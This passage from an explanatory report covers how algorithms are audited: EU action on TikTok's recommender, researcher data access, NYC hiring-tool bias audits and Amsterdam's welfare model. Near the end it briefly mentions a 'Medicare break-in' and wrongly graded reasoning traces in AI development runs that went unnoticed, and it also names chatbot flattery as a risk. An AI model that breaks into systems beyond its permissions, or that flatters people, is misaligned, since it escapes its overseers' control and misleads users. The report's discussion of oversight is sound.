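The first, on 6 February 2026, dealt with infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations, which encourage people to keep watching. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that the Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. TikTok could have observed both from its own logs. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. That figure does not measure how much of this use the design causes.

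TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", as Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports.

The second set, on 6 November 2026, concerned rabbit holes. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends, which can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. One official spoke of chains of hundreds or even thousands of similar videos.

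The investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. An official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. This supports the view that outside testing can settle a claim about outputs, although these investigators could demand internal records, which gave them much more than black-box access.

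They also tested the safeguards and concluded that dispersion does not work, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button stops having an effect after a while. The Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains that the button may be too weak because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit request to see less of something. Viewing time is a proxy metric, and it can be high whether a user is enjoying the feed or watching compulsively. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal, rely more on what users ask for, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly.

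The case rests on three claims. Test accounts and internal data can show the first two, that watching leads to more of the same and that the safeguards do not stop it. They cannot show the third, that the resulting sequences make people ill. For that, the Commission relies on published research and interviews with experts, according to StartupCafe's *Fenomenul „rabbit hole” pe TikTok*, which reproduces much of the Commission's announcement in Romanian. The alleged breach is a failure to assess and reduce a risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed harmed a particular person. But neither the announcement nor the officials' remarks in Martin's report include an estimate of how many users receive such sequences.

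Outsiders cannot repeat the tests because the Commission keeps its methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. A TikTok spokesperson told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented the platform's architecture. The spokesperson did not identify a specific error in the statement quoted in Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*.

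TikTok's case was still at the preliminary stage when Scott and Jahangir wrote on 1 December 2026. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report, reports 20 preliminary findings under the Act but fines against only three companies: X, Temu and AliExpress. Critics call the Commission hesitant. The Commission replies that its decisions have to withstand legal challenges, and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake. A case can end without a fine, as part of TikTok's did in December 2025, when the company made binding commitments on advertising transparency.

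### The choice that almost nobody makes

The Act also requires large platforms to offer a feed that does not use profiling. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), a Hungarian report that draws on Politico, quotes an official as saying that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. This figure alone does not show whether users prefer personalisation or have trouble finding the alternative.

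The Commission says TikTok has 170 million users in the EU. If the rate applies to them, about 340,000 use the other feed. But they chose it themselves, so comparing their wellbeing with everyone else's would not show how personalisation affects it.

### Data that no outside researcher has received

Researchers hoped that Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would give them data from platforms' internal A/B tests of new features, along with historical and real-time data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports these requests in its summary of a lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute.

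The press has made one such test public. According to a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review, which Martin relays, the company kept a control group of about 10% of its users from receiving changes meant to limit repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022. This does not establish that the missing safeguard contributed to his death. But if TikTok chose the group at random, comparing it with other users would give far better evidence about the safeguard than TikTok's count of removed videos.

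To obtain non-public data under Article 40(4), researchers apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, usually Ireland, makes the decision. Applicants must be affiliated with an academic institution and have a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment and certified security standards. They must also show that they cannot get the data elsewhere and apply separately for each platform. By 16 September 2026, almost a year after the rule took full effect, regulators had not approved any applications.

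Researchers also have to request data without knowing what platforms hold. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but Weller described the catalogues published so far as underdeveloped and superficial. A researcher who does not know that a platform records how often people abandon a video after pressing "not interested" is unlikely to request that data. Bruns therefore reports advice to combine legal access with scraping, data donation and other methods.

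The law's two routes to data suit different research questions. Public data may be enough to study which messages spread before an election. To study rabbit holes, researchers need the sequences of recommendations that individual users received. Those fall under the other route, which had not yet produced any data.

### Privacy, trade secrets and the charge of censorship

Platforms objected to compelled access, arguing that their data is highly sensitive and that researchers would handle it carelessly. Bruns reports the counterargument that these platforms regularly sell such data. X also cited data protection when it rejected researchers outside the EU. The Commission answered that the Act does not exclude them, and that X is responsible for ensuring that any transfer of data abroad complies with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

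These replies work well for public posts but less well for private records. A list of every video a teenager watched at night could reveal an eating disorder, even without a name. The vetting rules for non-public data are meant to reduce that risk, but they are partly why access takes so long. For many questions, researchers could work with the data inside a secure facility and take away only totals.

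In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy authorities, published its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*. The guidelines have no chapter on researchers' access, but they do not treat privacy as a reason to leave recommender systems unexamined. The board advises that collecting less personal data may itself reduce systemic risks, and that a platform that identifies such risks will probably have to carry out a privacy assessment as well. It also wants platforms to present the profiled and unprofiled feeds equally, without nudging people towards the profiled one, and to stop collecting data for profiling while someone uses the unprofiled feed.

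This last recommendation protects users but limits what overseers can learn, because a platform that stops profiling people who opt out will have less data for comparing their later experience with that of other users. Surveys of volunteers could supply some of the missing data.

A company can also object that access would expose trade secrets, such as its ranking formula or its plans for new features. This objection is weak for public data, which X was already selling to anyone who could pay. It is stronger for the results of internal experiments, which could help a competitor. To address it, the Act excludes researchers with commercial interests and has a regulator examine each request. The TikTok investigators said they did not need the exact algorithm, which suggests that many questions can be answered without the most valuable secrets.

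The charge of censorship comes mainly from US politicians. On 28 January 2026, the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee released the Commission's decision on X and called it the EU's "full secret censorship decision". Marsh and Seiling reply that the Commission has to publish its decisions anyway. They add that the section on data access covers posts that are already public, and does not give the Commission the "coveted" internal data that the committee's report described.

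For Article 40, the reply is convincing, since letting a researcher count posts does not remove any of them. Article 35 is a harder case because it requires platforms to change what they do. Commission officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content. Yet they chose lawful videos and want TikTok to recommend long runs of them less often, which would reduce the audience for some lawful speech. In defense of this, users could still search for the videos, and the Commission wants TikTok to follow users' own requests more closely. The intervention has to be argued on its merits, but someone who opposes it can still support the right to observe, because without data neither side can show what the feed does.

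### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission extended these duties to ChatGPT by classifying it as a very large online search engine, after the service reported at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (*Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari (2026) in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*. Bruns explains the search engine label by noting that ChatGPT now includes search functions and that the Digital Services Act has no category for large AI services.

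OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the requirement to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks. Its first report may show whether it treats flattery or emotional dependence as one of them. Google already added the risk of unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its 2026 assessment, according to Scott and Jahangir.

Researchers may gain less with chatbots than they did with X, because Article 40(12) covers public data and hardly any chatbot conversations are public. To study a chatbot's influence, they would need non-public data under Article 40(4), and a transcript of someone discussing their marriage or suicidal thoughts is more sensitive than a list of videos. An arrangement like Anthropic's pilot, in which researchers chose the questions and received only totals, might satisfy a regulator more easily than a request for the transcripts. Under the Act, a regulator rather than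 the company would decide whether researchers could ask their questions.

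## How are AI systems that decide about people audited?

When a bank uses an AI model to choose borrowers, it cannot observe whether the people it turned away would have repaid, because they never received the loan. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases that the system decided one way. This differs from a lack of access to existing records, such as the viewing sequences that TikTok could give researchers.

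### The loans that nobody made

Suppose a lender's model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the 600 (5%) default. Nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the model could have made anywhere from 30 wrong decisions, if none would have, to 430, if all would have. An auditor cannot narrow that range using the repayment records without an assumption about the rejected applicants, who are missing from them.

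The lender can narrow the range for the total number of wrong decisions with a perturbation, approving 40 of the 400 rejected applicants at random. Of these, 28 repay, which suggests that about 70% of the rejections were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 84%. That is about 280 wrong rejections among the 400. The total number of wrong decisions now lies between roughly 250 and 370.

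"Wrong" here means wrong in hindsight. If the lender earns €100 on a repaid loan of €1,000 and loses the full €1,000 on a default, it needs about 91% of borrowers to repay to break even. It could therefore be right to reject a group in which 70% would have repaid. On the same figures, the 40 test loans cost the lender €9,200 and leave 12 borrowers with a debt they could not pay.

The test also leaves chance to decide which applicants with identical files get a loan. This is easier to defend because all 40 would otherwise have been refused, but the lender should waive the usual penalties for those who default. The lender can reduce its losses by selecting more people who only just missed the cut-off. Everyone rejected must still have some known chance of selection, and the analyst must weight the results so that a person selected with a 1-in-20 chance counts as 20 people.

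Random approval is much harder to justify where a mistake could endanger someone. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. Courts want to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime, but they cannot observe either for someone they keep in jail. Some defendants stay there because they cannot pay the bail the judge set, so the outcomes courts observe also depend on who had money.

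An alternative is to use disagreements that already exist between decision-makers. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that a person rejected by one decision-maker might have been approved by another. Suppose chance decides which of two loan officers handles each application. The strict officer approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 20 default, and the lenient one approves 700 of 1,000, of whom 50 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 200 borrowers account for about 30 defaults, so about 85% of them repay. The lender learns this without making any test loans, but it still learns nothing about the 300 in every 1,000 applicants whom both officers would reject.

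Statistical corrections can fail when the decision-maker knew something that isn't in the file. For example, a loan officer may have rejected an applicant who mentioned on the phone that his employer was closing. Approved applicants with the same file would then be a poor guide to whether that applicant would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only a range of possible values for such cases. To get a single number, analysts must assume that approval was unrelated to the likely outcome among people with the same file, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.

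Employers have the same problem, because they never see how rejected applicants would have done the job. The experiment with recruiters and lenders described earlier avoided it only because every "applicant" had already completed the task. New York City's law on hiring tools leaves out job performance.

### How New York City's bias audits work

Since July 2023, employers in the city have been allowed to screen candidates with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the rules that accompany it centre on one calculation:

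impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the city's example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest selection rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

US regulators generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, and that New York City's Local Law 144 does not require tools to meet it or any other threshold. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

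Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website, but they do not have to publish the full audit. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the selection rates, the impact ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. Employers must also give the date they started using the tool. The summary must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

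### What an impact ratio leaves out

The impact ratio compares the rates at which a tool selects different groups. A tool that selected applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1, so a good result is no evidence that a tool selects the right people. The required tests also do not cover age or disability.

Missing data can change the result. The city's example leaves out 250 people because their sex or race was unknown. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the white selection rate stayed the same, the ratio would fall from 0.84 to below 0.8. After accounting for missing data, Gerchick and colleagues found that the tools in published audits could often be violating the four-fifths rule.

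Small groups cause the opposite problem, because a ratio can look alarming when it is based on too few people to mean much. In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and one more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if the summary gives the reason, the group's size and its selection rate.

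For tools that score applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. But an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives both groups an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and they are 18 men and 2 women, women's chance of an interview is one-ninth of men's.

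Pooling data can hide bias too. The city's example combines data from several employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that this obscures differences between positions. The invented figures below show how pooling can hide bias.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 20 of 80 (25%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 0.60 |
| Customer service | 15 of 20 (75%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 0.60 |
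| Both jobs pooled | 35 of 100 (35%) | 39 of 100 (39%) | 1.00 |

The tool puts women at a large disadvantage in both jobs. In the pooled data, women appear to do slightly better than men because most women applied for the job that was easier to get.

Cen and Alur add that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could follow the rules and reach different results for the same product.

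### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how many employers were following the law five months after it took effect. For the study, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants.

These numbers do not establish that employers are widely breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this definition. An employer without a posted audit may have no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be breaking the law. A visitor to the employer's website cannot tell which. The paper calls this "null compliance" and concludes that researchers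 can measure a compliance rate but not a non-compliance rate.

Employers also had a reason not to publish. The paper puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit based on a published ratio could cost much more. Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 ratios in that first set of audits were above 0.8. If employers with worse results kept them private, the published audits are themselves selective labels, and the 96% figure is weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

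Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 in all. The enforcing agency keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers or auditors had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The team saved permanent copies. Without these copies, outsiders could not have checked whether a tool's ratios had improved from one year to the next.

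### What the State Comptroller found

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

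The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint route by calling the city's 311 hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. They also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies that the department had already checked. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential issues. These were not proven violations, but the large difference suggests that the department's reviewers missed most of the issues.

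Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, add that the department received very few complaints and never checked whether its intake system was catching them. It also did not consistently use its arrangement for technical help from the city's technology office. Complaints would be rare if every employer complied, but also if applicants could not tell that a tool had rejected them and most of their calls went to the wrong office. The test calls allowed the Comptroller to distinguish between these explanations, just as seeded errors can show how many mistakes a reviewer catches.

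The department accepted most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, to train its staff, and to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare model

New York's auditors usually work with totals from a tool that is already in use. Amsterdam tested its tool before anyone depended on it, and gave reporters far more access than the New York law gives the public. The tool, a model called Smart Check, flagged welfare applications that seemed worth investigating. Investigators could then demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes.

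In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes filing a public records request in January 2023. The city immediately sent documents and code, but privacy law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. So the reporters designed their own tests, and city staff ran them and returned totals for eight demographic groupings. The totals covered three datasets and the model before and after a correction for bias.

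The reporters had to trust the city's figures. They saw no sign of manipulation, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. Lighthouse Reports still thinks this kind of remote access could become a template for auditing public algorithms without exposing personal data.

### Four measures of the same bias

The model calculated a risk score from 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. It did not use nationality or gender. It had learned from about 3,400 past investigations. This was another case of selective labels, because the city had no investigation results for people whom caseworkers had let through without an investigation. More than half of the training cases were marked as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

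The first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants differently, but the direction of the bias depended on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

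The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse by the last, because its flags on Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The measures conflict because the share of applicants who counted as worth investigating differed between the groups. Based on the figures, it was about 47% for Dutch applicants in these data and 60% for the others. With such a difference, closing the gap on one measure generally opens a gap on another. The shares came from caseworkers' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

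The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, a choice that no statistical test could have settled.

### Good results before the pilot, bad results in it

Amsterdam first ran its welfare model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before introducing a model. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

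To correct the model, the city's data scientists changed the weight of past cases in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been worth investigating and more to those whose cases had not. On the older applications, this almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and others, a gap the city had not checked. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

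In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding the applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold too low for real applicants, among whom problems were much rarer than in the training data. Raising the threshold could have fixed that. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot covered 800 women and 800 men. If the model wrongly flagged 12.2% of the women and 10% of the men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If the rates were 24.4% and 20%, the probability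 would be about one in thirty.

The accounts of the pilot disagree about what part people played in screening applications. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a person reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's entry *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, describes a check by an employee after the model had flagged someone. Such a check can catch false alarms, but it is not an independent judgement and does not cover the people the model cleared.

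### Why the city stopped

The project manager, Paul de Koning, told reporters the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot instead. He later said he would have found the bias very difficult to justify. The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy.

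Some critics had objected to more than the error rates. A council of welfare recipients and advocates wanted the experiment stopped in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that a model corrected for nationality could still discriminate against groups such as migrant women. The reporters' data would not reveal this, because each of its eight groupings covers only one characteristic. New York's rules do require audits to cover combinations of sex and race.

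The audit let the city find the problem and stop the model before it became permanent. But this returned the decision to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias and has postponed it several times. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still includes the claims that the model treats most groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. A resident who read only the register would not learn that the pilot had contradicted both claims.

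### What can the person affected find out?

Audits describe groups. Someone whose loan application fails usually wants to know about one decision, and EU law offers several routes to an answer.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 also lets them obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

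The word "solely" limits these rights. According to Amsterdam's register entry, staff checked every flag and an employee made the final decision, so the city could argue that Article 22 did not apply. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. In 2025, in a case about a customer who had been refused a mobile phone contract, the court ruled that a company must explain in an understandable way the procedure it actually applied, and that handing over a formula is not enough. It suggested that a company could tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This amounts to reporting a perturbation, for example, that €300 more monthly income would have led to approval.

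Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, even if the decision is not fully automated. The listed systems include many used for hiring, credit and public benefits. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

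Applicants in New York learn less. The employer must tell them at least ten business days in advance that it will use a tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. They can ask what type of data the tool collects, but Local Law 144 gives them no right to their score or to the reasons for a rejection. They can request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, also relies on notices. Cunningham and Witt report that legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version that employers state the core reasons for an adverse decision.

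Even a full explanation of one decision cannot reveal unequal treatment. An applicant may learn that the model rejected her because of a gap in her employment, but not whether it also rejected men for the same reason.

### Auditing the companies that build the models

An employer's auditor usually tests another company's product. *Null Compliance* notes that most employers lease their tools, and that neither they nor their auditors typically have access to the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its model. If the vendor built its tool on a general-purpose language model, a third company holds part of the evidence.

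Legislators have started to address AI audits and the companies that carry them out. Illinois SB 315 concerns audits of the developers of general models. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state. Enrolment would help the public identify auditors and report misconduct, but would not by itself give auditors access to records. New York's experience suggests checking whether such laws let developers decide for themselves that they are exempt, whether auditors can see the underlying records or only a summary, and whether anyone keeps the reports in one place.

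Some developers have offered access voluntarily. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for embedding third-party evaluators within AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

Embedded evaluators could see more than any auditor described so far, if companies opened the relevant systems to them. They could read training records, internal test results and incident logs while a model was still in development. An evaluator could have searched these for the Medicare break-in or the wrongly graded reasoning traces. But OpenAI's own staff had the same access and noticed neither in time, so evaluators would also need tools for searching millions of runs and enough people to follow up what they found.

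The value of the pledges will also depend on whether evaluators can publish findings the company dislikes. New York's rules disqualify an auditor who helped develop the tool or has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. No such rule applies to a voluntary pledge unless the company writes one into the contract, and the company can end the arrangement.
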